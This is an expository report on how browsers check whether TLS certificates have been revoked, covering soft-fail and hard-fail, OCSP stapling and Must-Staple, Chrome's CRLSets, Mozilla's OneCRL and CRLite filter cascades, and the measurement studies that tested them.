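The researchers started with 74 scans of the internet, run roughly once a week between October 2013 and March 2015. Each scan tried every address in IPv4, the older and more common numbering system, and recorded any certificate it received. Removing those that no browser would have trusted left about 5.1 million website certificates. The researchers also downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day for six months to see which of these the CAs had revoked.

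By March 2015, CAs had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates. Most of these revocations were due to Heartbleed, but the figure had been above 1% before it. Among certificates that websites were still using, fewer than 1% were revoked, so most owners who revoked a certificate had also replaced it. The old certificates were still useful to anyone who had stolen their keys.

The revocation list for a certificate was often large, and a browser would have to download it before it could finish opening the connection. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered very few certificates. For the median certificate, the list was 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. Saved copies were of limited use because 95% of the lists expired in under 24 hours.

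To test browsers, the researchers created their own CA and installed it as trusted on each test system, which let them produce any combination of good, revoked and uncheckable certificates. They built 244 test cases, which varied the length of the certificate chain, whether the certificates used CRLs or OCSP, whether the website had an EV certificate, and how the status server failed (for example, its name did not exist or it never replied). They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system with default settings. The main results for ordinary, non-EV certificates follow.

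| Browser | What it checked | If it couldn't check the website's own certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 on desktop | Almost nothing online | Accepted it |
| Firefox 40 on desktop | The website's own certificate, by OCSP only | Accepted it |
| Safari 6 to 8 on desktop | The whole chain | Accepted it |
| Internet Explorer 10 | The whole chain | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | The whole chain | Refused it |
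| Browsers tested on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | Nothing | Accepted it |

No browser checked every certificate in a chain and refused whatever it couldn't check. Even Internet Explorer 11 accepted some chains when it couldn't get the status of a CA certificate higher up, though it came much closer to hard-fail than Langley's claim that "everyone does soft-fail" suggests. Mutton had also reported in 2014 that all the major browsers used soft-fail by default, so the Internet Explorer result may reflect a later change or something about the tests. If that result is right, Microsoft found a fairly strict rule tolerable, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate sites the rule blocked.

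Mobile browsers performed worst. None of those in the study checked for revocation at all, though phones were carrying a growing share of web traffic. The researchers believe that browser makers did this deliberately to save users' bandwidth. But that doesn't explain why both Android browsers requested a stapled OCSP reply from websites and then ignored it, even when it marked the certificate as revoked. Reading the reply would have required no extra connection. The researchers could not test Firefox for Android, which did check for revocation, according to GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*

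### The case for checking anyway

Gibson was Langley's most persistent critic. The day after Heartbleed became public, he began building a website with a revoked certificate so that people could test their browsers. Chrome opened the site, and users reported this to Google as a bug. Chrome's developers blocked the site by hand. Gibson took the manual block as proof that Google's list of revoked certificates didn't work, since by his count it contained at most 2% of those on the web.

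On GRC's pages, Gibson accuses Langley of rejecting a useful check because it is imperfect. He concedes that an attacker in the right place on the network can block a check, but says many attackers are not. He also describes a case in which blocking doesn't help the attacker. A laptop downloads and saves a CA's revocation list on a safe home network, and its owner later connects to an attacker's Wi-Fi in a café. The attacker can block new queries, but the laptop already has the list and rejects the stolen certificate. Mutton makes the same point and adds that CAs could let browsers keep a list for up to ten days.

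Langley replied in ImperialViolet that this would hardly ever happen. Browsers used OCSP when they could, so they had no reason to download the list. Windows did fetch a CA's full list under an obscure rule, once it had saved 50 or more OCSP replies for that CA. But CAs knew about the rule and split their lists to keep their bandwidth bills down, so the saved list probably wouldn't include the attacker's certificate. The later finding that most lists expired within a day also counts against Gibson, because a list saved at home in the morning might be out of date by the evening.

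Langley added that Gibson was really arguing for sending revocations to browsers in advance, which Chrome was already doing on a small scale. He had never claimed that Chrome's list was complete. In a quick search he found 4.2 million revocations, which would take up 39 MB, and he guessed that five years of growth would raise this to about 300 MB per user. He wasn't convinced that revocation was worth so much of a phone's storage and bandwidth, which were also needed for other security measures.

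Gibson also cited his own experience, writing on GRC that he had used Firefox's hard-fail setting since it first appeared and had never had a problem with it. This suggests that status servers were fairly reliable on the networks he used. But it is weak evidence of what would happen if every browser switched, because almost nobody used the setting in 2014, so an attacker had little to gain by knocking a status server offline.

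Liu and colleagues make a better case for hard-fail. They accept that an attacker on the same wireless network can switch off soft-fail checks, and conclude that browsers should refuse certificates they can't check. Users would then know about the risk, and customers would put pressure on CAs with unreliable servers. CAs could handle heavy traffic by spreading copies of CRLs and OCSP replies across many servers, as large websites do, because these are signed files that don't change for hours or days.

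That is a reasonable answer to Langley's worry about attacks, but it doesn't help the hotel guest, whose browser can't reach any of the copies. Pressure on CAs would also take time to build, and until then the first browser to switch would look broken next to its competitors.

Gibson and Langley did agree on one possible solution. A certificate could include a marker requiring browsers to reject it unless the website sent a recent OCSP reply with it. The browser would not need to contact the CA, so an attacker would gain nothing by blocking the query. The hotel's login page would also work, as long as the hotel's server supplied the reply.

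## Making the website carry the proof: stapling, 2011 to 2018

The marker that Gibson and Langley both favoured builds on stapling, in which a website fetches a recent OCSP reply about its own certificate and sends it to every visitor. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Blake-Wilson, 2006) already let servers send certificate status while opening a connection, mainly to save bandwidth. *TLS Extension Definitions* (Eastlake, 2011) updated that standard.

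### How stapling works

The website's server requests the status of its own certificate from the CA's OCSP responder, just as a browser would, and saves the signed reply. When a browser connects, it requests status information in its opening message. The server sends its certificate, followed immediately by the saved reply. The browser then checks the reply's signature, dates and status. Eastlake requires the browser to end the connection if the reply is unsatisfactory.

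The browser can trust a reply that comes from the website because the CA signed it, so the website can't change "revoked" to "good". *Microsoft achieves world domination in OCSP stapling*, by the internet survey company Netcraft, reports that in July 2013 around 900 stapled replies marked the server's own certificate as "revoked". One came from a website of Maybank, Malaysia's largest financial institution.

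Stapling removes most of the delay, because the stapled reply arrives with the certificate and needs no extra connection. Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) reports that a browser's own status query took about 350 milliseconds when it succeeded and timed out about 15% of the time. Stapling also protects privacy, because the CA receives requests only from the website's server and doesn't learn who is visiting. It reduces the CA's workload too, since a site with a million visitors a day might need only a few replies a week. For these reasons, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2017), which oversees internet standards, recommended stapling to all websites.

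The 2011 standard allows only one reply per connection, which covers the website's own certificate but not the CA certificates above it in the chain. A 2013 extension by Yngve Pettersen lets a server send several replies, but few sites adopted it.

Stapling spread mostly where it was the default. Pettersen (2012), in *Servers with TLS Stapling enabled*, scanned 575,371 servers and found that 6.8% stapled. Among servers running Microsoft's IIS, which had stapling on by default from Windows Server 2008, 24.5% did. Only 55 of the 319,580 Apache servers stapled, but Apache had added the feature just that February. A year later, Netcraft found stapled replies with 22% of certificates, and 96% of those replies came from Windows machines.

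### When the attacker leaves the reply out

Someone who steals a website's key runs their own server and decides what it sends. Eastlake warned that such a server "could (and probably would) pretend not to support" stapling. Under the standard, a browser that insists on a status check should contact the CA itself or break off the connection. But an attacker near the user can block the query to the CA, as Langley had pointed out. A browser that broke off whenever a stapled reply was missing would have refused more than nine in ten of the servers in Pettersen's scan.

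The browser can't tell a thief who is withholding a reply from an honest site that has never set up stapling. The standard *X.509v3 Transport Layer Security (TLS) Feature Extension* (RFC 7633; Hallam-Baker, 2015) solves this by letting the CA put a mark in the certificate, usually called Must-Staple. The mark means that the legitimate server will always send a reply. If none arrives, a browser that supports the mark treats the certificate as invalid.

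The thief can't remove the mark, because the CA signed it as part of the certificate. The thief also can't switch to an unmarked certificate unless the CA has issued one for the same key. Older browsers ignore the mark, so a site could adopt it without shutting them out.

Under the standard, a CA should add the mark only if the certificate holder has said that it intends to staple. The CA should also publish the first OCSP reply before it hands over the certificate, and the website should wait for that reply before it starts using the certificate. Otherwise browsers would refuse a valid certificate in its first minutes.

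Even with Must-Staple, a thief who saved a "good" reply before the revocation can staple it until it expires. *Short-Lived Certs* (Sleevi, 2015) put the limit at ten days. That is still a large improvement on soft-fail, which let the thief keep using the certificate until it expired.

The mark also does nothing about certificates that an attacker gets by fraud, since the attacker would ask for a certificate without the mark. Hallam-Baker says such cases need controls that take effect before the CA issues the certificate.

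Firefox began enforcing Must-Staple with version 45, which Mozilla scheduled for March 2016. If the stapled reply was missing, the browser showed an error page that users could not click past. Let's Encrypt added support in May 2016, so site owners could get a Must-Staple certificate for free.

### Was the web ready?

Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), tested each party that had to cooperate. In a snapshot of 112.8 million valid certificates from April 2018, over 95% supported OCSP, but only 29,709 had the Must-Staple mark, which the paper gives as 0.02%. Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of these. Among the million most popular websites, they found 100 marked certificates. Ordinary stapling was much more common. About 35% of the popular domains whose certificates supported OCSP stapled an OCSP reply.

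To test the CAs, the researchers chose up to 50 certificates for each of 536 OCSP responders, 14,634 in all. They queried the status of each certificate every hour from April 25 to September 4, 2018, from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. Two responders never answered, and another 29 never answered queries from at least one of the six locations. One of these, which served a certificate for the American bank Wells Fargo, returned an error to every query from São Paulo until the researchers reported the fault in late August.

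The overall failure rate is uncertain. The paper reports that 1.7% of requests failed on average, but its averages by location range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the figures must contain an error or use different definitions. They support only a rough estimate of a few percent, varying by region.

Of the 536 responders, 211 had at least one outage as seen from at least one location, and most outages lasted a couple of hours. (The paper gives the share as 36.8%, although 211 out of 536 is 39%.) On April 25, Comodo's responder failed for two hours for the clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Fourteen other responders failed with it because their domain names pointed to Comodo's servers. Using a single scan of popular websites from May 1, the researchers estimated that about 163,000 domains could not have obtained a status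 reply from those places during the outage.

The 163,000 websites would not necessarily have gone offline under Must-Staple, because replies were typically valid for a week and a server that already had one could have kept sending it through the outage. For this reason, Chung and colleagues did not consider the responders a barrier to wide use. Logs from Akamai, a company that delivers web content for other sites, also showed no failed requests over about 60 hours, though its servers contacted only about 20 responders.

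Eight responders consistently sent malformed replies, such as an empty file, the single character "0" or a page of JavaScript. Eleven others issued replies valid for over a month, in one case for 1,251 days. A thief could have replayed a "good" reply for as long as it remained valid. Fifteen sent replies dated slightly in the future, which a browser with an accurate clock would reject.

The researchers also found responders that contradicted their own CA's revocation list. They queried responders about 728,261 unexpired certificates that CAs had listed as revoked. Five responders returned "good" for at least one revoked certificate, and another returned "unknown" for all 5,375 certificates it was queried about. Two of the CAs explained that they kept separate databases for the list and the responder. Very few responses were wrongly "good", but stapling offers no protection against them because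 the browser receives a false reply with a valid signature.

For the browser test, the researchers bought a domain, obtained a marked certificate and turned stapling off. They visited the site with 16 combinations of browser and operating system, all of which requested a stapled reply. Only Firefox on desktop computers and Android rejected the certificate when no stapled reply came. Chrome, Safari, Opera, Internet Explorer, Edge and Firefox on iPhones opened the site without querying the CA themselves.

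### The faults in Apache and Nginx

The researchers then tested two popular web server programs using their own OCSP responder, which they could make fail on demand.

| What the server should do | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a reply before the first visitor arrives | No: the first visitor waits | No: the first visitor gets no reply |
| Save the reply and reuse it | Yes | Yes |
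| Stop sending a reply once it has expired | No | Yes |
| Keep a valid reply if the responder fails | No | Yes |

Apache's handling of failures was probably the most damaging fault. If Apache requests a new OCSP reply while the responder is briefly down, it deletes the reply it already has, even if that reply is valid for another five days. It then sends visitors either nothing or the responder's error message. If the site has a Must-Staple certificate, Firefox users can't open it until the responder recovers. OCSP replies are valid for a week, so Apache could have avoided this by continuing to send the old one.

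Nginx's developers had already listed its fault as a limitation in 2012. In *Must Staple Draft*, a discussion among CAs and browser makers, Tiemann (2012) pointed out that Nginx divides its work among several processes, each of which fetches its own reply. A server with 16 processes would therefore turn away 16 visitors for each certificate before it stapled reliably. Users had asked for a fix more than three years before the 2018 tests. Both programs also left stapling off by default.

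### Why everyone waited

Tiemann, then chief technology officer of the CA DigiCert, doubted that site owners would want the mark. He asked, "What do they stand to gain?" and said that a failure outside their control could take down their site. In the same *Must Staple Draft* discussion, Langley (2012) replied that this was what hard-fail meant, and that a couple of CAs had reported interested customers.

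Tiemann's question was a good one, because the mark helped a site owner only if someone stole the key, the CA revoked the certificate and the thief then intercepted a visitor using Firefox. Chrome users got no extra protection. But any fault in the owner's server or the CA's responder could shut Firefox users out of the site straight away. *Designing a new security header* explains that if 1% of visitors don't get a stapled reply, their browsers drop the connection and the website receives no report of it.

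The other parties had little reason to go first either. CAs could neglect their responders because soft-fail browsers hid the failures. In a 2017 Cloudflare post, *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, Sullivan mentions responder outages lasting several days that didn't affect the sites concerned. With so few marked certificates in use, the developers of Apache and Nginx heard from few people whose sites had broken. Browser makers would have annoyed their users for the sake of about 30,000 certificates. Chung and colleagues expected browsers to move last, after servers and responders had become reliable. The mark never caught on, and Let's Encrypt stopped issuing it in 2025.

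### Chrome's reasons

In *Feature request*, a thread on a mailing list for Chrome's security developers, a user posting as osiris... (2016) asked why Chrome hadn't followed Firefox. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, answered that anyone who turned on stapling in Apache or Nginx would "serve junk to a portion of your users". Users' computers also caused trouble, for instance when their clocks were wrong, and website owners had no good way to discover that visitors were being turned away.

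The user objected that this was the site owner's risk to take, that owners could monitor their own OCSP replies, and that the browser should do what the certificate specified. Sleevi replied that the harm would extend beyond the owner, because people who see needless errors learn to expect failures and disregard warnings on other sites. He said that Chrome's measurements showed the feature was "not quite ready for prime time", and that Mozilla hadn't measured the problem.

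The user asked to see the measurements. Emily Stark, another member of the Chrome team, pointed to general data on connection errors, research on warning fatigue and Chrome's experience with key pinning, a setting that had led some sites to lock out their own visitors. None of this measured how often Must-Staple would fail. The 2018 tests showed that Sleevi was right about Apache and Nginx, but they didn't measure how many visitors would have been affected. His argument about other sites seems weaker for a mark that each owner has to request, at least while few owners request it.

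Chrome tried a milder version called Expect-Staple, which reported missing replies to the site owner but still opened the page. Owners had to contact the Chrome team to be included. According to a 2019 message in the same thread, Google closed the request for Must-Staple as "Won't Fix".

### Where stapling worked

Defenders of stapling blame the server software. In 2015 Sleevi himself published a list of ten requirements for supporting stapling properly. A server should save replies to disk so that they survive a restart, check each one before using it, and start requesting a replacement halfway through its validity period. He noted that Microsoft's IIS already met nearly all of the requirements. If a reply is valid for seven days, a server following these rules has at least three and a half days to get the next one, far longer than the typical outage in the 2018 study.

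Caddy, a newer web server, follows the same approach and staples by default. One of its supporters, who admits bias, recalls in *OCSP Request failed with following message* that major OCSP outages made gnu.org and many other sites unreachable in Firefox while sites running Caddy stayed up. No independent count supports this, but a server that keeps valid replies on disk would be expected to stay reachable during an outage.

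Cloudflare provides better evidence because it operates on a much larger scale. Its first system, like Nginx, looked for a reply only when a visitor arrived. The company replaced it with a central service that fetches replies in advance and copies them to all its servers. Sullivan, who also worked on the 2018 study, reports that Cloudflare then stapled a valid reply on over 99.9% of connections. The company was confident enough to use a Must-Staple certificate on its own blog, but advised customers not to use them yet because a newly uploaded certificate could go several seconds without a reply.

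Cloudflare needed the CAs' help to do this. One CA issued replies that lasted an hour and published each new one only as the old one expired, which left no time to fetch a replacement. At another, about one request in six failed because some of its machines had broken and it hadn't noticed. Browsers had hit such faults for years and quietly opened the page anyway. Cloudflare needed the replies, so it noticed the faults and reported them, and several of the CAs fixed them.

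Must-Staple gave the job of fetching evidence to the party that wants to be accepted, as Rivest had proposed in 1998. A website can start days ahead, keep trying and complain to a CA that it pays, whereas a browser has a fraction of a second and no relationship with the CA. A thief gains nothing by withholding the reply. An AI developer that had to show a cloud operator a recent statement from the registry would likewise gain nothing by withholding it. If its licence were suspended, it couldn't get a new statement, and failing to show the old one would only stop its training run sooner.

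## Lists of revoked certificates pushed to browsers, 2012 to 2025

Must-Staple failed partly because CAs, website owners and the makers of server software all had to act before browsers could safely enforce it. A browser maker can avoid that dependence by collecting revocations itself and sending them to every copy of its browser in advance. It downloads the CAs' revocation lists, compresses them and distributes the result through the browser's existing rapid update system (Let's Encrypt, 2022). The browser then checks certificates on the user's device against this compact record of revoked certificates, or pushed revocation set.

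### Chrome's CRLSets

In February 2012 Google announced the CRLSet, a list of revoked certificates that it pushes to Chrome. According to ImperialViolet, Chris Bailey and Kirk Hall of the CA AffirmTrust had proposed the idea to the CA/Browser Forum in April 2011, shortly after the Comodo break-in. A CRLSet takes effect without a browser restart, unlike the new versions of Chrome that Google had previously released to deal with serious incidents.

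Google chooses which certificates to list in CRLSets, the lists it pushes to Chrome. *CRLSets*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says their main purpose is to block certificates quickly in emergencies, though they also include some ordinary revocations. Google's crawler fetches the CAs' revocation lists at most once every few hours, checks their signatures and includes some of the revocations it finds. Google publishes the code that reads a CRLSet but not the process that generates one.

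According to an older version of the page on Chromium's site, Google capped the set at 250 KB and preferred lists that covered EV certificates. It kept only revocations that had no reason code, the code "unspecified", or one of three codes for a compromise. Several CAs had asked Google to keep their lists confidential, so it didn't publish which lists it used.

### Blocking updates and blocking lookups

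A thief in a café can defeat a soft-fail status query just by blocking it while the victim is connecting. Langley pointed out on ImperialViolet that to defeat a pushed set, the thief has to block updates constantly from the moment of revocation.

Suppose a CA revokes a certificate on Monday, Google adds it to the CRLSet on Tuesday, and the victim visits the café on Friday. By then the victim's laptop has been online at home and at work, and any of those connections could have delivered the update before a thief who controls only the café's network had a chance to block it.

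The argument is weaker against a government that controls a country's connections, because it can block updates indefinitely. It also depends on the device having been online since the revocation. If the laptop had been switched off since Sunday, the thief would need to block updates only from the moment its owner opened it in the café. An attacker who acts before the update exists doesn't need to block anything. In 2014 and 2015, about 60% of the revocations that reached a CRLSet did so within a day, and more than 90% within two days.

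### What Chrome left out

Liu and colleagues found about 11.5 million revoked certificates on the CAs' lists, but only 41,105 of them (0.35%) ever appeared in a CRLSet. Even for the 1,000 most popular websites, CRLSets included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

If one CA's list grew enough to push the CRLSet over its 250 KB cap, Google would typically drop that list and notify the CA. A CA that revoked thousands of certificates after a disaster could therefore lose its coverage when its revocations mattered most.

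A decade later, in 2025, Mozilla counted 35,000 entries in Chrome's recent CRLSets, about 1% of the four million revocations then in force. In October 2024, Schanck had found 28,669 entries in a CRLSet, or 0.33% of the 8.7 million certificates then revoked. The share rose mostly because the number of revoked certificates more than halved between the two counts, while Chrome's list grew by about a fifth.

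Google defended its short list on the grounds that the vast majority of revocations are purely administrative. The argument has some merit. In April 2026 the CA SSL.com carried out a mass revocation because a vendor's software had checked domains in a way that didn't fully follow the industry's rules. The checks had still given the right results, and SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes the revocation as a compliance matter with no sign of compromise. A browser that ignored those revocations would probably have put nobody at risk.

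It is hard to tell which revocations are dangerous. Google had to rely on the CAs' reason codes, which are often missing, and Mozilla says the codes CAs do use often don't correspond clearly to a security risk.

CAs also had trouble working out what Google would include. In March 2015 a Polish CA reported that Chrome still showed a client's revoked certificate as valid. In *Chrome revocation checking problem* (2015), Erwann Abalea replied that Chrome would surely block such certificates if the CA removed the reason code "unspecified" and Google used the CA's list. Although Abalea was a specialist, he could only offer what he had understood "last time I checked". Chromium's page, however, listed "unspecified" among the codes that Google accepted.

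Chrome has since concentrated on stolen keys. Schanck quotes a July 2024 message from Adrian Taylor to a Chromium developers' list, saying that Chrome should now block certificates revoked with the key-compromise code within 24 to 48 hours. On October 16, 2024, Schanck counted 28,575 revocations with that code, almost exactly the size of that day's CRLSet. Mozilla's developers also believe the two sets are basically the same, according to *Chrome uses a curated revocation list*, a note in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. This helps when a website owner reports a stolen key and the CA records the reason properly. But only about 0.3% of revocations carry the code, and Chrome users remain exposed if the owner or the CA gives another reason or none.

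### OneCRL

Mozilla began in 2015 with an even smaller list, OneCRL, which covers only CA certificates. Mozilla's early plan, *Security/Features/Browser CRL*, conceded that a list inside the browser would "not solve revocation in general" and ruled out adding compromised certificates from ordinary websites.

Choosing the important revocations works better for CA certificates. There are few of them, and anyone who steals a CA's key can sign a certificate for any website, so every such revocation is worth including. OneCRL had only 357 entries in January 2017.

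An incident in October 2026 showed why browser makers need a list like this. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered private keys belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra, and he reports in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (2026) that one of them was the number 4. Arghire (2026) reports in *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* that the keys were compromised for eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates, which link a CA's root to its customers' certificates. Browser makers could block those eight without blocking the rest of the CA.

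### CRLite: a filter for a known set

In the original *CRLite* paper, Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017) proposed sending browsers every revocation. The 12.7 million revoked certificates they had found would have taken up more than 160 MB in the CRLSet format. They needed something much smaller that never gave a wrong answer.

Engineers had already considered Bloom filters, which are compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set. To store an item, a program uses one or more hash functions to convert it into positions in a row of bits, then marks those positions. To test an item, the program checks its positions. If any is blank, the item is definitely not in the set, but if all are marked, either the item is in the set or other items have marked the same positions. In a filter of revoked certificates, such a false match would make the browser reject a website whose certificate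 had not been revoked.

A Bloom filter can in principle give false matches for an unlimited number of items, because any item can be tested against it. Larisch and colleagues observed that browsers only need answers about certificates that exist and haven't expired. It had become possible to list nearly all of those through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which CAs submit the certificates they issue. Apple's devices require logging for certificates issued after October 15, 2018, and Firefox began requiring it in version 136, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025).

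A central service called an aggregator reads the logs and the CAs' revocation lists, and sorts every known certificate into revoked or valid. It builds a filter from the revoked certificates and tests every valid one against it. The few valid certificates that match by coincidence go into a second filter, as exceptions to the first. Any revoked certificates that match the second filter by coincidence go into a third, and so on until there are no more coincidental matches. The resulting filter cascade is exact for the certificates the aggregator knew about.

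Suppose there are 12 certificates, of which three are revoked (serial numbers 11, 20 and 38) and nine are valid (7, 12, 15, 17, 24, 26, 30, 33 and 41). In this example, each certificate's position is the remainder when its serial number is divided by 8 at level 1, by 5 at level 2 and by 3 at level 3. Real systems instead use hash functions that scramble their input.

| Level | Stored | Positions marked | Matched by coincidence |
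|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 bits) | Revoked: 11, 20, 38 | 3, 4, 6 | Valid: 12, 30 |
| 2 (5 bits) | Valid: 12, 30 | 2, 0 | Revoked: 20 |
| 3 (3 bits) | Revoked: 20 | 2 | None |

To check certificate 17, a browser divides 17 by 8 and gets remainder 1. Position 1 is blank at level 1, so the certificate is valid. Certificate 11 gives remainder 3, and position 3 is marked, so the browser goes on to level 2. The remainder there is 1, and position 1 is blank, so the certificate is not one of the exceptions and is revoked. Certificate 12's positions are marked at levels 1 and 2 but blank at level 3, so it is valid. Certificate 20's positions are marked at all three levels, so it is revoked.

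The 16 bits give the right answer for all 12 certificates, but can give the wrong one for a certificate issued later. If a CA issues number 43, the remainder is 3 at both levels. That position is marked at level 1 and blank at level 2, so the browser would wrongly conclude that the certificate was revoked.

Firefox therefore has to know which certificates a filter covers. A logged certificate carries signed timestamps showing when the logs accepted it. The filter includes the range of timestamps the aggregator read from each log. If none of a certificate's timestamps falls within the range for its log, Firefox ignores the filter and checks for revocation another way. A log may take up to about a day to publish a certificate it has accepted, so the newest certificates are usually outside the range.

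A cascade saves space when there are many certificates and few of them are revoked. A tiny example can't show this, since 12 bits would be enough to record whether each certificate is revoked. A real cascade from November 2020 had 27 levels and about 43 million bits, or 5.4 MB, according to the blog Insufficient Coffee (2020). Larisch and colleagues had estimated a first download of 10 MB and daily updates of 580 KB.

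Mozilla's filter cascades grew with the web and averaged about 18 MB by mid-2024. Mozilla usually published a new one every ten days, with 800 kB of additions a day in between, so a user would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days. Mozilla had tried CRLite on 1% of ordinary Firefox users and found the bandwidth prohibitive.

### How small the record can be

Schanck began with the theoretical minimum. Suppose *n* certificates exist and *r* of them are revoked. A message of *k* bits can take only about 2^*k* different forms, and each possible choice of *r* certificates needs a form of its own. The number of bits must therefore be at least about the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. For large sets this is close to

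*n* × *H*(*p*), where *p* = *r*/*n* and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The function *H* measures how hard it is to predict whether a given certificate is revoked. It is 0 when none or all are revoked, and has a maximum of 1 when half are.

On October 31, 2024, Mozilla's aggregator had recorded 903 million unexpired certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. The revoked fraction *p* was therefore about 0.0096, and its binary entropy *H*(*p*) was about 0.078. Multiplying *H*(*p*) by 903 million gives roughly 71 million bits, or 8.85 MB, which is about eight bits for each revoked certificate. Mozilla's filter cascade for the same data took up 15.1 MB.

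Schanck's replacement, the clubcard, has only two levels, an idea Schanck credits to the cryptographer Mike Hamburg. A certificate's hash determines certain positions in a table of bits, and the browser checks whether those bits add to an even number. The aggregator fills the first table by solving a huge set of equations, so that every revoked certificate gives an even total. A valid certificate also gives an even total half the time, by chance. If the browser runs the test on six columns of bits, about one valid certificate in 64 passes all six.

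With the October figures, about 14 million valid certificates would pass the first level by chance, along with the 8.7 million revoked ones. To separate the two groups, the aggregator chooses the second level's bits so that the revoked certificates give an even total and these valid ones an odd total. By Schanck's size formula, this would take about 9.5 MB, already close to the minimum.

The actual clubcard was 7.0 MB, smaller than the 8.85 MB minimum just calculated. That minimum applies only if every choice of 8.7 million certificates is equally likely, but some CAs revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others. Suppose two CAs have 1,000 certificates each and 100 revocations between them. If any 100 of the 2,000 certificates could be the revoked ones, the formula gives roughly 570 bits. If all 100 belong to one CA, the aggregator can record that the other has none and use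 roughly 470 bits for the first.

Schanck's clubcard handles each issuing CA separately in this way, which lowers the minimum for the October data to 6.31 MB. The 7.0 MB clubcard is about 11% above that minimum. Dividing the certificates by expiry hour as well would lower the minimum to 5.17 MB, although the extra labels would use up some of the saving.

The same technique would also work for a short list like Chrome's CRLSet. Schanck encoded the 28,575 key-compromise revocations in 85 kB, while that day's CRLSet was 540 kB. Browsers on desktop computers no longer need to leave out most revocations to save space.

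### What Firefox users received

After the early trial, Mozilla rolled out CRLite in the release version of Firefox with version 135, according to its newsletter, and enabled it for everyone on Windows, Mac and Linux from version 137, in 2025. Firefox downloads a full set of revocation data, about 4 MB, every 45 days and an update every 12 hours, for an average of 300 kB a day. Without CRLite, a browser would have to keep downloading the CAs' own lists, about three thousand totalling 300 MB, to stay current.

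Mozilla accepted less frequent updates to save bandwidth. Schanck had estimated that updates every six hours, with a full set every 20 days, would use 493 kB a day. Mozilla cut this to 279 kB by sending updates every 12 hours and full sets about half as often. Twelve hours is still much shorter than the nine-day worst case in Huston's revocation list.

The median time to set up an encrypted connection also fell, from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds, as the share of revocation checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%. Schanck attributes an earlier improvement of this kind mainly to Firefox making fewer OCSP queries.

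CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks among users of Nightly, Firefox's test version. In another 5%, the filters didn't cover the certificate, probably because it was very new or came from a company's private CA. In the remaining 2%, the user had not downloaded any filters.

Larisch and colleagues had argued that a complete set of revocations would make hard-fail practical. This is largely true for certificates that the filters cover, because Firefox has a definite answer even on a hotel network, and an attacker can't remove it. But if Firefox had refused every certificate outside the filters, it would have blocked new websites and company networks. For those certificates, it fell back on a stapled reply or an OCSP query. Mozilla then planned to switch off OCSP for most certificates from version 142.

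### Phones, Chrome and Safari

Mozilla turned on CRLite in Firefox for Android in late 2025, starting with version 145. *Enable CRLite on mobile*, the Bugzilla entry for the change, shows that phones download their filters from a "priority" channel. The name suggests that these filters cover only some revocations. If so, Mozilla has accepted on phones the kind of compromise it criticises in Chrome, presumably to save data.

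Chrome's approach had not changed much by March 2026. According to Chromium's page, the set still covered only some revoked certificates. Chrome did not generally make online checks, though a company could turn on OCSP for its employees.

Since iOS 11 and macOS 10.13, Apple has sent its devices a list of revoked certificates drawn from the lists of the CAs it trusts. Apple's *TLS security* doesn't give the list's size or how often devices receive it. It describes an unusual rule for CAs with too many revocations to list, under which the device may require an OCSP reply and refuse the certificate if none arrives. This hard-fail check depends on the CA still running an OCSP responder.

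There is some evidence that Apple's list has gaps. In 2025 a developer visited a test website whose certificate Let's Encrypt had revoked an hour after it became valid. Safari opened the site on a fresh copy of macOS, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked it. In the forum thread *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, an Apple engineer called the matter complex, declined to explain it and suggested filing a bug report. One test site isn't enough to estimate how many revocations Safari misses.

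### Mass revocations

A pushed set is small because revocations are rare, so a mass revocation can make it grow suddenly. Schanck calculated the effect for a hypothetical CA with 180 million 90-day certificates, about the size of one of Let's Encrypt's issuing certificates. If the CA normally revokes 0.1% of them, it adds 0.29 MB to the clubcard. If it revoked a random half of them, it would add 25.4 MB, more than three times the size of the whole October set.

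A more realistic accident would affect the roughly 14 million certificates issued in one week. If the CA revoked all of them, the current design would need more than 10 MB for that CA. Dividing certificates by expiry time would reduce this to 0.27 MB, because the aggregator could mark whole groups as revoked. If the CA revoked only half of that week's certificates, this approach would need 2.24 MB, because the record would have to distinguish revoked certificates from valid ones. Mozilla said in 2025 that this was why it was developing better ways to divide certificates.

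### Old copies

A computer that has been offline for a month still has the last set of revoked certificates it downloaded, so its browser can keep refusing all of them and misses only later revocations. Larisch and colleagues saw this as an advantage over online checks, because an attack on the servers that distribute updates would have to last a long time to do much damage.

The browser still needs a rule for what to do when its set of revoked certificates is too old. In the 2020 version of CRLite, Firefox fell back to OCSP in that case, as Insufficient Coffee explains, so an attacker who could keep the set out of date could then block the OCSP query too.

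Browser makers chose soft-fail for a similar kind of pushed data, the list of approved Certificate Transparency logs. Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox both stop requiring certificates to be logged if their list is more than 70 days old. An attacker who can block updates for ten weeks can therefore turn off the check. If browsers kept enforcing the requirement, one that had stopped receiving updates would gradually lose access to honest websites that use newer logs.

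### Trusting the browser maker

With a pushed set, users rely on the browser maker to collect the revocations and deliver them correctly. A dishonest or careless one could leave out a revocation or mark a valid certificate as revoked. Outsiders can read the finished CRLSet but can't check why Google left something out.

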